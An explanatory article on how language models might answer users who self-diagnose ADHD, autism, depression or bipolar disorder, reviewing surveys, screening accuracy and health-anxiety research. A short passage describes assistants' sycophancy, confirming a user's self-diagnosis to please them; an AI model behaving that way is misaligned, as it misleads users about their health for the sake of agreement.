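# How language models should respond when users diagnose themselves with a mental health condition

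## What self-diagnosis is and how it reaches a chatbot

Self-diagnosis in mental health means deciding that one has a particular disorder without a professional assessment, or despite the result of one. People commonly diagnose themselves with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a lasting pattern of inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness), autism, depression, or bipolar disorder, in which depression alternates with episodes of abnormally high mood and energy. They used to do this with books, then with search engines and social media, and now they also do it with chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. The chatbot then has to respond to the self-diagnosis in some way, even if the user only wanted help with a timetable.

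*Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Underhill and Foulkes, 2024) describes how self-diagnosis usually happens. Someone in difficulty looks up symptoms online or comes across people with similar troubles, learns about a specific disorder, comes to believe that it explains their experience, and starts using its name as a label for themselves. Someone who reads about bipolar disorder and worries about having it has not self-diagnosed unless they come to believe they have it.

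Some people take a screening questionnaire before they bring a self-diagnosis to a chatbot, and a high score can feel like a diagnosis. These questionnaires are short symptom checklists used to identify people worth assessing. The PHQ-9, a common one for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually prompts a clinician to look further. Somebody newly bereaved, or a parent exhausted by a newborn, can score 10 or more without having a depressive disorder. A formal diagnosis is one that a qualified professional makes using published criteria, which in most countries come from the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM, or the World Health Organization's ICD.

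### What a formal assessment checks

When an adult who suspects ADHD sees a clinician who works from the DSM, the clinician first checks their symptoms against two lists. One has nine symptoms of inattention, such as losing things and leaving tasks unfinished, and the other has nine of hyperactivity and impulsiveness. An adult needs at least five from one list, and they must have lasted at least six months. Several must have been present before the age of twelve, so someone whose symptoms began at thirty, after a new job or a divorce, does not meet the criteria however well the present symptoms match. The symptoms must also interfere with work, study or social life and occur in more than one setting, such as home and the office.

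Then the clinician looks for other explanations, since poor sleep, anxiety, depression, cannabis and thyroid disease can all impair concentration. The clinician often also wants to hear from someone else, such as a parent or partner, or to see old school reports, because adults don't reliably remember their childhoods.

Clinicians focus on different evidence for different disorders. For depression, the manual requires five of nine symptoms, nearly every day for two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms need not have begun in childhood. A careful clinician will also ask about past periods of high energy and little need for sleep, because these suggest bipolar disorder, which is usually treated differently. An autism diagnosis depends heavily on early history, and a parent's memory may be the best record of it.

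No blood test or scan can confirm or rule out any of these four diagnoses, and much of an assessment consists of asking questions. A chatbot can ask many of the same questions, but it cannot call a parent or order a thyroid test, and it has only the information the user chose to type.

### The messages an assistant receives

Labels reach an assistant in messages that want quite different things from it.

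| What the user does | Example |
|---|---|
| Asks a tentative question | "I never finish anything. Could this be ADHD?" |
| Makes a settled claim | "I'm autistic. I worked it out last year." |
| Gives the label as background to another request | "I have ADHD, so plan my revision in short blocks." |
| Asks for confirmation | "I match every symptom of bipolar. You agree, don't you?" |
| Asks for help obtaining medication | "What should I tell the doctor so that I get stimulants?" |
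| Mentions a formal diagnosis | "My psychiatrist diagnosed depression in March. How do I tell my boss?" |

A user who asks whether their symptoms could be ADHD is still undecided and open to facts on either side. Someone who says they worked out last year that they have it isn't asking for an opinion, and may have spent months reading first. If a user mentions ADHD when asking for a revision plan, the label hardly matters, because short study blocks won't harm someone who doesn't have it. Questioning the label there would be tiresome, but opening with "people with ADHD like you" would confirm the diagnosis in passing. A user seeking medication takes the label to a prescriber, who may rely on answers the user has rehearsed.

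A formal diagnosis is not a self-diagnosis, and mentioning one gives the assistant no reason to question it. But when a user writes "I have ADHD", the assistant can't tell from those words alone whether a specialist diagnosed them or they recognized themselves in a video. It can ask, or write an answer that suits both cases. A possible diagnosis can also turn into an assumption during a conversation. A user may begin by asking whether they have ADHD, and ten messages later both the user and the assistant may be assuming they do, though nobody has answered the question.

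### Why people diagnose themselves

Underhill and Foulkes point out that there has been little empirical research on this. They analyzed 1,195 comments by 813 contributors from 87 Reddit threads, dating from July 2022 to June 2023, and grouped what people wrote into five themes. The commenters included people with formal diagnoses and onlookers as well as people who had diagnosed themselves, so the study describes attitudes but can't be used to estimate what share of people act from any one motive.

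The theme most directly related to motive is that self-diagnosis gives people a way to understand themselves when they cannot get a professional assessment. Commenters described assessments they could not afford and waits lasting years, and some called a clinical diagnosis a "privilege". Several who eventually got one remembered the uncertainty beforehand as the hard part and said the label relieved it. Even sympathetic commenters mostly saw self-diagnosis as a stopgap until a professional could take over.

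Commenters also disagreed over who the expert is. Most sided with clinicians, arguing that people who already believe a label applies to them will interpret their behaviour to fit it. Others replied that clinicians rely on what patients tell them anyway. One wrote, "A doctor can't look at you and say you are depressed." Their argument is partly right, because much of an assessment is questioning, but clinicians also look for other explanations and consider the parent's account. Some commenters accepted "I think I have" a disorder but rejected "I have" it.

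Two of the themes are about harm. Commenters feared that a self-diagnosis could become self-fulfilling, and one teenager described pretending to have dissociative identity disorder, in which a person experiences more than one distinct identity, then coming to believe they had it while school and friendships fell apart. Commenters also accused teenagers on social media of either mistaking ordinary sadness for illness or faking illness for attention. They did not explain how they told the two groups apart, and this part of the study is better evidence of hostility towards young people who use diagnostic language than of what those young people are doing.

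The last theme, that no one is believed any more, follows from that hostility. People with formal diagnoses complained that so many others casually claimed to have a condition that theirs were no longer taken seriously. People without a diagnosis apologised for seeming to self-diagnose, and one commenter took "ages" to see a clinician because others kept insisting that there was no anxiety to treat. Some users who bring a label to a chatbot will already have been disbelieved, and a brisk expression of doubt will sound to them like more of the same.

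Underhill and Foulkes excluded comments that dealt only with ADHD, autism or other neurodevelopmental conditions because they expected people to have different reasons for self-diagnosing these, especially the wish to make sense of a lifelong identity. This leaves a gap for anyone designing an assistant, since users will bring up both neurodevelopmental and mental health conditions. Long waits, at least, seem to affect both groups. Members of the British counselling body NCPS report a significant rise in clients who identify as neurodivergent, a term that covers ADHD and autism, and many of these clients are on long National Health Service waiting lists.

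Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* reports that researchers who ran an early US survey of young people pointed to low cost, immediacy and a sense of privacy as reasons for turning to a chatbot. Lack of access may matter less than preference. When the British charity Mind commissioned a poll on why people used chatbots instead of formal support, 31% said they preferred AI and 18% said they could not get formal support. People who prefer AI already know that doctors exist, so telling them only to "see a professional" gives them very little.

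### How many people do it

Many surveys now cover chatbots and mental health, but hardly any measure self-diagnosis. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. It estimates that 19.2% of that age group, about 8.2 million people, had at some time used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey. RAND, an American research institute, summarized the survey in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), and the figure has been widely repeated. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, still led with "nearly one-fifth" in November 2026.

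The growth is probably real, but the two surveys are less comparable than they look. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) dates the 13.1% to 2024, but McBain (2025), the paper on the earlier survey, dates the fieldwork to February to March 2025, which would put the surveys about nine months apart. The wording also seems to have changed. The earlier survey covered advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026), the later one added "stressed", which is much more common among students than the other feelings. The researchers also did not ask what the conversations were about, so the 19.2% would include both a girl who wanted to calm down before an exam and a boy who had decided that he was bipolar.

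Other surveys report different shares, largely because they use different denominators. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as had almost half of the users in severe distress. Its denominator excludes people who don't use generative AI, which raises the share. At the low end, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a share of 2.7% among more than 24,000 students in England.

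For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues screened 4,387 people in April 2024 on a website that recruits paid research volunteers. Their final sample was 270 people who regularly took emotional or mental health matters to ChatGPT. Diagnosis was among the purposes these people described in their own words, along with treatment, companionship and help with decisions. About 65% of them had no diagnosed mental health disorder. Some people therefore do use a chatbot for diagnosis, but a sample of regular users cannot show how common this is in the population.

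The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of psychologists in an April 2026 survey had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. This could be true even if very few patients do so. If each psychologist had seen fifty patients, and one patient in a hundred had used AI to self-diagnose and mentioned it, about 39% of psychologists would have met at least one such patient (one minus 0.99 to the fiftieth power). The true rate among patients could be well above one in a hundred, since people often keep quiet about this. In the RAND survey, 63.3% of the young users had told nobody. The psychologists who answered may also be unusual, because only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey.

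A much larger figure comes from the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), which reports that more than 52% of "consumers" have used AI to self-diagnose. But the only respondents the association describes are more than 770 counselors and more than 2,000 members of the American Psychiatric Association. The questionnaire, NBC and American Counseling Association's *OPINION SURVEY OF AMERICAN COUNSELING ASSOCIATION MEMBERS*, is addressed to association members and asks for their observations. The 52% is therefore probably the share of clinicians who have seen clients do this or have done it themselves, and it should not be quoted as a rate among the public.

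*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported in October on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Respondents reported a 49% rise over twelve months in patients using AI for support, and 87% worried about inaccurate information. Support is again broader than self-diagnosis, and the 49% figure is based on practitioners' impressions rather than a count of patients. Nobody has published a sound estimate of how many chatbot users bring a self-diagnosis. A developer who wants one would get a better estimate by sampling its own conversations than by borrowing any of these percentages.

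### The possible answers

Suppose a user writes, "I've realised I have ADHD. I lose my keys every day and I'm about to fail my course." An assistant can acknowledge the experience by accepting that the distress or difficulty is real, whatever its cause, and saying that it sounds exhausting and that the course matters. It can confirm the label by telling the user that this is ADHD. It can redirect by declining to judge and pointing the user to a doctor or a service. Or it can question by asking for facts that would make the label more or less likely, such as whether the trouble began in childhood or how the user has been sleeping, and by naming other explanations.

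An assistant can combine acknowledgement with any of the other responses. The common mistake is to confirm the diagnosis out of politeness, by saying "living with ADHD is exhausting" instead of "this sounds exhausting." The assistant can also ask questions before making a referral, which makes the referral more useful because the user then has something definite to take to the appointment.

Assistants are inclined to confirm a self-diagnosis because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If one user blames ADHD for their lost keys and another blames stress, a sycophantic assistant would agree with both, and both may well like the answer. In the RAND survey, 91.7% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but AJMC reports that the researchers cautioned that part of this approval may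 reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what they are told.

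## Judging how likely a self-diagnosis is to be right

Confirming a self-diagnosis would do little harm if self-diagnoses were nearly always right. Their accuracy seems to depend heavily on the condition, and it is hard to measure because researchers have mostly used questionnaires to check whether people who diagnose themselves have the symptoms. They have seldom had a clinician assess whether those people have the disorder.

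### Depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder

Between July 2020 and April 2022, Rutter, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be*, surveyed a national panel of 1,123 adult Twitter users in the United States and students at a large Midwestern university. The number of students is 2,237 in the abstract but 2,337 in the tables, and the larger number fits the paper's stated total of 3,460.

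The researchers asked everyone whether they had ever received a clinical diagnosis of each disorder on a list. The possible answers were "Yes", "No, but I should be", "I don't know" and "No", and the second is close to a self-diagnosis. Participants also filled in severity questionnaires, which measure how bad someone's symptoms have been over the past week or two. These are some of the average scores:

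| Questionnaire and sample | "Yes" | "No, but I should be" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, adults | 12.1 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| Depression, students | 10.6 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Generalised anxiety, adults | 16.7 | 13.9 | 8.5 |
| Generalised anxiety, students | 13.2 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Insomnia, adults | 16.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Insomnia, students | 14.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| Mania, adults | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
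| Mania, students | 4.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

For depression and insomnia, people who thought they should have a diagnosis scored about as high as people who had one, and far higher than people who answered "No". The scores of the first two groups were slightly further apart for generalised anxiety, a disorder of persistent, wide-ranging worry. For panic and social anxiety, these two groups scored about the same among the students, but in the adult panel people with a diagnosis scored clearly higher.

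The mania scores show no such pattern. The two samples may have used different scoring, so only comparisons within a sample mean much. Even people with a bipolar diagnosis scored no higher than those without one, so the mania questionnaire can't show whether people recognise bipolar disorder in themselves. It covers only the past week, and most people with bipolar disorder are not manic in any given week. On the depression questionnaire, people who thought they should have a bipolar diagnosis averaged 13.0 in both samples, against 8.0 and 7.0 for those who answered "No". They were clearly unwell, but their scores would fit ordinary depression just as well.

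A severity questionnaire is weaker evidence than a clinical interview, mainly because it measures how bad the symptoms are but not what is causing them. Rutter and colleagues had no clinician interview the participants, and they acknowledge that they could hardly distinguish one disorder from another. Participants also reported both their belief and their symptoms, so someone convinced of having depression may have answered the questions with that in mind. Some of the people who answered "Yes" had been diagnosed years earlier and may have recovered since. If so, their lower scores would bring down the group's average and make it easier for the undiagnosed to match.

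If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the adults who thought they should have a depression diagnosis scored below 10, the usual threshold for further assessment. The researchers conclude that self-reports of depression and anxiety "can be trusted as clinical indicators". The self-reports do seem to show that these people are usually suffering, but not that they have usually named the right disorder. The survey did not ask about ADHD or autism.

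### Autism

Several studies have compared adults who identify as autistic without a diagnosis with adults who have one. Ahuvia, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying as Autistic Without a Formal Diagnosis*, recruited 147 self-identified and 115 diagnosed adults in the United States through the survey website Prolific. On the RAADS-14, a 14-item autism screening questionnaire, 94.5% of the self-identified group and 93.9% of the diagnosed group reached the cut-off, with average scores of 29.8 and 28.8. Sturm, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Exploration of the RAADS-R with Autistic Adults*, also found that the two groups answered a related questionnaire very similarly, while people unsure whether they were autistic differed more from the diagnosed group. *Psychometric evaluation of the Comprehensive Autistic Trait Inventory* (2025) reports some differences between the groups,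 none larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

All of this evidence is self-reported, however, and a formal autism assessment also relies on observed behaviour and other people's accounts. Ahuvia and colleagues note that these do not always agree with self-reported traits, and that researchers had not yet explored them in self-identifying adults.

Even in self-reports, people who diagnose themselves with autism do not perfectly match those with a formal diagnosis. Brosnan (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of a Dimensional Assessment of the Diagnostic Criteria*, asked 1,076 people to rate themselves on the two halves of the autism criteria. Those who had diagnosed themselves reported social difficulties similar to those of the formally diagnosed, but fewer restricted and repetitive behaviours, such as rigid routines and intense, narrow interests. The criteria require both, so somebody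 with only social difficulties does not meet them. Ahuvia's team found no significant difference in repetitive behaviour, so it remains unsettled whether the two groups differ in this respect.

*Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism* (Banker, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) compared people who scored high on autistic traits online with autistic adults whom clinicians had evaluated in person. The two groups reported similar levels of autistic symptoms, but the online group reported more social anxiety and avoidance. According to PsyPost's *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses*, the clinically diagnosed adults chose fewer friendly responses in a simulated story than the online group did, even though both groups reported similar feelings towards the characters. Among the clinically diagnosed adults, self-reported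 traits were not meaningfully related to the clinicians' assessments. The researchers selected the online group by trait score, not self-diagnosis, so the study shows what a questionnaire can miss but not how often self-diagnosed people are wrong.

Estimating how often people are right when they diagnose themselves with autism requires data on people who suspected autism and then had an assessment. David and Deeley (2024), in *Dangers of self-diagnosis in neuropsychiatry*, cite a specialist clinic where only about half of the people referred with a strong suspicion of autism met the criteria. Many of the others had obsessive-compulsive disorder, social phobia or depression, all of which are treatable. Many people who diagnose themselves never get a specialist referral, so the proportion could be quite different among chatbot users.

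Among adults assessed for autism at a clinic, questionnaire scores help somewhat to predict who will be diagnosed. In *Exploring the Role of Empathy in Understanding the Social-Cognitive Profile*, adults diagnosed with autism had a median score of 36 for autistic traits, compared with 28 for those whose assessment ruled it out.

### What a positive screen is worth

A user who suspects ADHD may already have scored high on a screening questionnaire. Two figures describe the accuracy of such a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. But someone with a high score wants to know how likely it is that they have the condition. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the tested group who have the condition:

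positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the base rate of the condition is 3%. The test flags 27 of the 30 people who have the condition and 97 of the 970 who don't, so only 27 of the 124 positive results, or about 22%, are right. At a base rate of 30%, the same test flags 270 people correctly and 70 wrongly, so about 79% of the positive results are right.

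Real screens are often less accurate than this. The usual one for adult ADHD is the ASRS, a self-report scale developed with the World Health Organization. Adamou, Fullen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD*, cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.87 for a six-question version in primary care. *Impaired health-related quality of life, and depressive symptoms* cites 0.92 and 0.69 for the ASRS. Putting these figures into the formula gives very different predictive values:

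| Base rate | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 | ASRS at 0.83 and 0.87 | ASRS at 0.92 and 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 56% | 48% | 30% |
| 30% | 79% | 73% | 56% |

At low base rates, specificity matters most, because nearly everyone who takes the test doesn't have the condition. A published predictive value is also of little use outside the group it came from. The source of the last pair of figures cites a predictive value of 0.48, which the formula gives only if about 24% of the people tested had ADHD.

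Chamberlain, Cortese and Grant (2021), in *Screening for adult ADHD using brief rating tools*, gave the six-question ASRS to 642 young adults in the UK and 579 in the US, none of them in treatment for a mental health condition. It flagged 26.0% of the UK group and 17.3% of the US group. An international meta-analysis puts the rate of adult ADHD at about 2.5%, so the researchers estimated that only about 11.5% of the positive results were correct. They did not interview anyone, so the estimate depends on the 2.5% figure. It also in effect assumes that the screen caught every real case; if it missed some, the true figure would be lower. The screen's original validation study reported a specificity of 99.5%, which would make about 78% of positive results correct at the same base rate, but the results from these two groups imply a specificity nearer 80%.

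Adamou and colleagues studied 49 consecutive adults who had been referred by their doctors, or had referred themselves, to a National Health Service ADHD clinic in Yorkshire. A trained physician assistant first interviewed each person for 45 minutes and judged whether a full assessment was worthwhile. Clinicians who did not know that judgment then fully assessed everyone regardless. Of the 48 people who completed the process, six (12.5%) were diagnosed with ADHD. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 25%, but even at 25%, most people whose suspicion was strong enough for a referral would not have ADHD.

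### Which group a chatbot user belongs to

Applying any of this to a chatbot user requires a base rate, and nobody knows the right one. Something has prompted a user to write "I think I have ADHD", so the 2.5% rate for adults in general is presumably too low. People on a clinic's waiting list seem a closer match, but they have gone to the trouble of seeking a referral. Their rate also varies widely between clinics and conditions, from an eighth in Yorkshire to about half at the autism clinic. Adamou's team add that people who recognise themselves in social media descriptions may be lowering the proportion of true cases among those who come forward.

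Some users will have a formal diagnosis and not mention it. *Increased risk of provisional premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) among females* reports that 27.8% of participants who thought they had ADHD said a clinician had diagnosed it. The other 72% may or may not have had ADHD.

The clinic's 12.5% already includes the effect of suspicion, because everyone in that clinic had a suspected case of ADHD. Using it as a base rate and then treating the user's suspicion as further evidence would count suspicion twice. A screening score may add something, but probably less than the table suggests, because the ASRS is less specific among people with other psychiatric conditions. Adamou's team cite one study of adults with major depression in which its specificity was 0.69 and its sensitivity only 0.60.

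A designer could reasonably assume that a self-diagnosis of ADHD with no supporting history is more likely to be wrong than right, but still plausible enough that the assistant shouldn't dismiss it. A self-diagnosis of depression is more likely to be right, before the assistant considers other evidence, because depression is much more common. In Rutter's adult panel, 42.1% of people reported having been diagnosed with depression at some time, against 10.8% for bipolar disorder. That panel was unusually unwell, but depression is also the more common of the two in the general population.

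### What looking things up adds

People who diagnose themselves have usually read about the condition first. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) tested whether such reading makes people more accurate, in a study of 5,000 American adults in April 2019. Each participant read one of 48 short case descriptions, which included common illnesses and emergencies such as a heart attack, and imagined that it was happening to a close relative. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses, chose how urgently the person needed care and rated how anxious they would be. They then searched the internet, for about 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

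The share of participants with the correct diagnosis among their three rose from 49.8% before the search to 54.0% after it. Their judgement of urgency barely changed, with 74.5% right before the search and 74.1% after. Average anxiety stayed at 3.3 out of 5, and confidence didn't change. Twenty-one primary care doctors, working without the internet, gave the correct diagnosis in 95.7% of cases.

The small improvement is the net result of 9.6% of people changing from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% changing from a right one to a wrong one. The researchers describe the remaining 85.1% as anchored on their first diagnosis. However, they seem to have counted only changes between right and wrong, so some of the 85.1% may have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another.

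The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without searching, so a second look at the case may account for part of the gain. Its results are also weak evidence about anxiety in people worried about their own symptoms. Self-diagnosis is harder in one important way, because each written case came with the relevant details already picked out. A person who suspects bipolar disorder has to work out that a week of sleeping three hours a night in 2019 matters more than last Tuesday's bad mood. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot could ask about that week, but whether the final answer is better also depends on the model's accuracy.

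### Facts that change the likelihood

A fact helps in judging a self-diagnosis if it is much more common among people with the condition than among people who merely resemble them. Losing one's keys is weak evidence of ADHD because tired and anxious people lose theirs too. The facts below are more informative, but none is conclusive.

| Label | More likely if | Less likely if | Common look-alikes |
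|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Symptoms began before age twelve, cause problems in at least two settings and persist when life is calm; a relative or old school report agrees | Symptoms began in adulthood, or come and go with mood, stress or substance use | Poor sleep, anxiety, depression, trauma, substance use, thyroid disease, gambling and other impulse-control disorders |
| Autism | Social differences go back to early childhood and occur together with repetitive behaviour, a strong need for routine, intense interests or unusual sensitivity to noise, light or touch | The difficulty is mostly fear of being judged, or began after a particular event | Social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder, ADHD, depression, trauma |
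| Depression | Low mood or loss of interest has lasted most of the day, nearly every day, for two weeks or more, with changes in sleep, appetite or energy | The mood lifts within a day or two, or the person has had past periods of unusually high energy | Bereavement, bipolar disorder, underactive thyroid, sleep apnoea, alcohol, trauma |
| Bipolar disorder | There have been distinct periods, lasting days or longer, of unusually high or irritable mood and energy with little need for sleep, and other people noticed | Moods change within hours, or the highs occur only with drugs or alcohol | Substance use, overactive thyroid, ADHD, trauma, borderline personality disorder |

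For ADHD, screening questionnaires usually leave out the facts in the second column. Chamberlain and colleagues recommend that non-specialists check most of these facts before relying on the ASRS, and also look for any other disorder that would explain the problem better.

The Yorkshire clinic's results give some idea of how useful such checks are. Its physician assistants looked for signs of ADHD during the interview, symptoms before age twelve, difficulties in at least two areas of life and a serious effect on functioning. They found all four in 29 people, of whom only six had ADHD. None of the 19 people who lacked one or more of the four had it. Lacking any of the four therefore made ADHD much less likely, while having all of them raised the likelihood only from 12.5% to 20.7%. Six cases are too few to give the exact numbers much weight, but the small increase makes sense because the physician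 assistants did not screen out people with another condition that might explain their symptoms. An assistant that confirms ADHD because a user answers "yes" to questions about childhood and work would also be failing to consider other conditions.

A chatbot should also ask about other possible causes of the symptoms. If a user sleeps five hours a night, or began having trouble concentrating after an assault, that may explain their symptoms, but a symptom list would miss it. An underactive thyroid can cause low mood and exhaustion, and an overactive one can cause restlessness and poor sleep. A chatbot can at least ask about unexplained weight change or unusual sensitivity to heat and cold.

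Substance use is particularly hard to separate from bipolar disorder. David and Deeley describe someone who sees highs and lows throughout their life, regards alcohol and drugs as self-medication and adopts the bipolar label. A clinician might conclude that heavy use and withdrawal are causing the mood swings, in which case treatment should start with the substance use and the person may not need a mood stabiliser. It helps to ask whether any of the highs occurred during a sober period. The two conditions can also occur together, so finding another explanation doesn't rule out the original label.

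People can only choose a label they have heard of. In *Self-Diagnosis in Psychiatry and the Distribution of Social Resources*, the philosopher Sam Fellowes suggests that public awareness influences which diagnosis someone picks, because conditions overlap and some are much better known than others. A user may have carefully compared their experiences with the traits of autism without considering obsessive-compulsive disorder. Naming the alternatives gives such a user information they could not easily have looked up.

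### Whether people can know from the inside

Defenders of self-diagnosis, especially of autism, often argue that autistic people know autism best. They say clinicians rely on stereotypes, looking for an obsession with trains and missing a girl's equally intense interest in ponies. They add that an hour in a clinic shows little of how someone copes elsewhere. Critics answer that untrained people don't know other conditions well enough to rule them out, and tend to see signs of the condition they already suspect. Experimenters have produced false self-diagnoses by giving people information.

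In *Establishing the Accuracy of Self-diagnosis in Psychiatry*, Fellowes (2025) sets out what each side would have to prove, without taking a side himself. He first points out that the argument from self-knowledge can be circular, because a person has an autistic person's insight only if they are autistic, which is the question. The argument can avoid this by claiming only that if someone is autistic, they will be able to tell. But autism takes many forms, and each autistic person knows only their own from the inside. They still have to compare their own experience with a general description of autism, and with other conditions that involve similar social difficulties and repetitive behaviour.

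Self-knowledge also helps much less with the opposite error, where someone wrongly decides that they are autistic. Such a person has never experienced autism, so they may not notice that their own experience is different. Fellowes concludes that lived experience could help more autistic people recognise that they are autistic without reducing the number of mistaken self-diagnoses.

Self-knowledge may raise sensitivity without changing specificity. Suppose that 2% of adults are autistic and all of them recognise it. If 5% of other adults wrongly decide that they are autistic too, only 29% of self-diagnoses are correct. If only 0.5% do, 80% are correct. The studies that compare self-identified with diagnosed adults can't show which error rate is closer to the truth, because nobody independently assessed the self-identified group. Their results are consistent with most self-identified people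 being autistic, but also with many having other conditions that produce similar questionnaire answers.

The critics' evidence also has gaps. David and Deeley argue that self-diagnosis leads to misdiagnosis and can steer people away from care that would help. The autism clinic's results partly support them, since about half of the suspected cases did not meet the criteria, but dismissing them all would also have been wrong about half the time. Rutter's results on depression are evidence against treating people as poor judges of their own distress.

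Clinicians can be wrong too. Cisgender women made up 53.5% of the self-identified group in Ahuvia's survey but 27.0% of the diagnosed group. Either women are more likely to identify as autistic by mistake or clinicians are missing autistic women. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, which fits other research on underdiagnosis. If they are right, some people who don't receive a diagnosis from a clinic are right that they are autistic. Fellowes notes that the DSM warns about masking, in which autistic people hide their traits, and about subtler signs in women, but he knows of no data on how much clinicians take these warnings into account.

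Some people reject the official criteria altogether, so comparing their self-diagnoses with clinicians' diagnoses can't prove them wrong. Fellowes replies that they still need some way to tell that they have autism and not another condition that the manuals describe equally badly. He thinks this question remains even if autism is called an identity, because a person can adopt the label that fits best among those they know, then learn of another and decide that the first was a mistake. When a user says "I'm autistic", an assistant can't tell whether they mean that they meet the DSM criteria or that the criteria are wrong. The difference matters most when the user wants something that depends on the official criteria, such as disability benefits or adjustments at work.

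## Avoiding added anxiety and false self-diagnosis

An assistant's answer to a self-diagnosis can add to the user's anxiety or persuade someone who has no disorder that they have one. Most research on these problems concerns search engines, social media and workshops, so it applies to chatbots only indirectly.

### Health anxiety and online searching

Psychologists have mostly approached the problem of added anxiety by studying health anxiety, a persistent fear of having or developing a serious illness. They compare it with how much people look up health information online and with cyberchondria, which is repeated online health searching that raises distress and continues despite it.

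Wang, Hu and colleagues pooled 16 studies with 4,920 participants and found a correlation of 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1, between health anxiety and searching. This means that differences in searching account for only about 8% of the differences in health anxiety. An earlier meta-analysis of 20 studies with 7,373 people found a correlation of 0.34. It also found a much stronger correlation, 0.62, between health anxiety and cyberchondria. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, 2021) found nearly the same correlation, 0.63, across seven studies with 3,069 people.

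The cyberchondria figure is higher partly because researchers include distress in the definition. Anxious people are more likely to report distress about anything to do with their health, so the definition itself accounts for some of the correlation. The lower figure is the relevant one for most people who bring a self-diagnosis to a chatbot, since reading about ADHD for a few evenings isn't cyberchondria.

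None of these correlations can show that searching makes people anxious. Anxiety may lead people to search, searching may make them anxious, or a frightening new symptom may cause both. Researchers could separate these explanations by following people over time or by assigning some of them to search, but they have rarely done so. Yang and Xu's *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life* found 87 studies published up to October 2025, all of which measured participants only once. Levine and Mehrotra did instruct people to search and found no change in average anxiety, but their participants were imagining a relative's illness.

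It's also unclear how well this research fits mental health. Only one of Yang and Xu's 87 studies focused on people with a psychological disorder, and health anxiety is usually a fear of physical disease. Unlike someone who fears cancer, someone who suspects they have autism may hope to hear that they do. Several of the Reddit commenters in Underhill and Foulkes's study found a label a relief. The anxiety research probably applies best to users who dread the label they ask about, as many people do with bipolar disorder.

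### The reassurance cycle

Suppose a student sleeps badly for three nights, feels unusually talkative and starts to worry that she has bipolar disorder. She looks it up and reads that a few short nights before an exam don't amount to mania. She feels better for an hour. Then she remembers overspending in the spring, wonders whether that changes the answer, and searches again.

When searching for an answer relieves a user's worry, she becomes more likely to search again the next time she feels worried, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. She also never finds out that the worry would have faded without an answer. Clinicians call this kind of habit a safety behaviour because people do it to feel safe, even though it keeps the fear going.

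Schenkel describes a disagreement among researchers about whether searching for symptoms online relieves anxiety at all. The most common definition of cyberchondria, from Starcevic and Berle, treats searching as a failed attempt at reassurance that raises anxiety immediately. Anyone who accepts this definition has to explain why people keep searching when it makes them feel worse. Other researchers think searching lowers anxiety at first and maintains it only in the long run. Schenkel proposes a hypothetical model that combines the two views, in which searching sometimes reassures people and sometimes doesn't. This unpredictable reassurance could keep people searching, just as unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines.

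None of these researchers measured whether a chatbot speeds this cycle up or slows it down. Sandra and Inzlicht (2026), in *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, expect generative AI to amplify the harms of mental health information but offer no data. There are reasonable arguments both ways.

A chatbot could speed up the cycle because it answers at any hour, however often the user asks, and can address the user's latest doubt directly. If the student asks about her spending in the spring, she gets an answer about that specifically, which may be more soothing than a page of search results and so more habit-forming.

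On the other hand, people who use search engines tend to misread the top result as the most likely cause of their symptom. A chatbot can tell them which causes are common and which are rare. It has to do so clearly, because users could misread the order of its list in the same way. At least within a single conversation, a chatbot can also recognise that the user keeps asking the same question, which a search engine doesn't point out.

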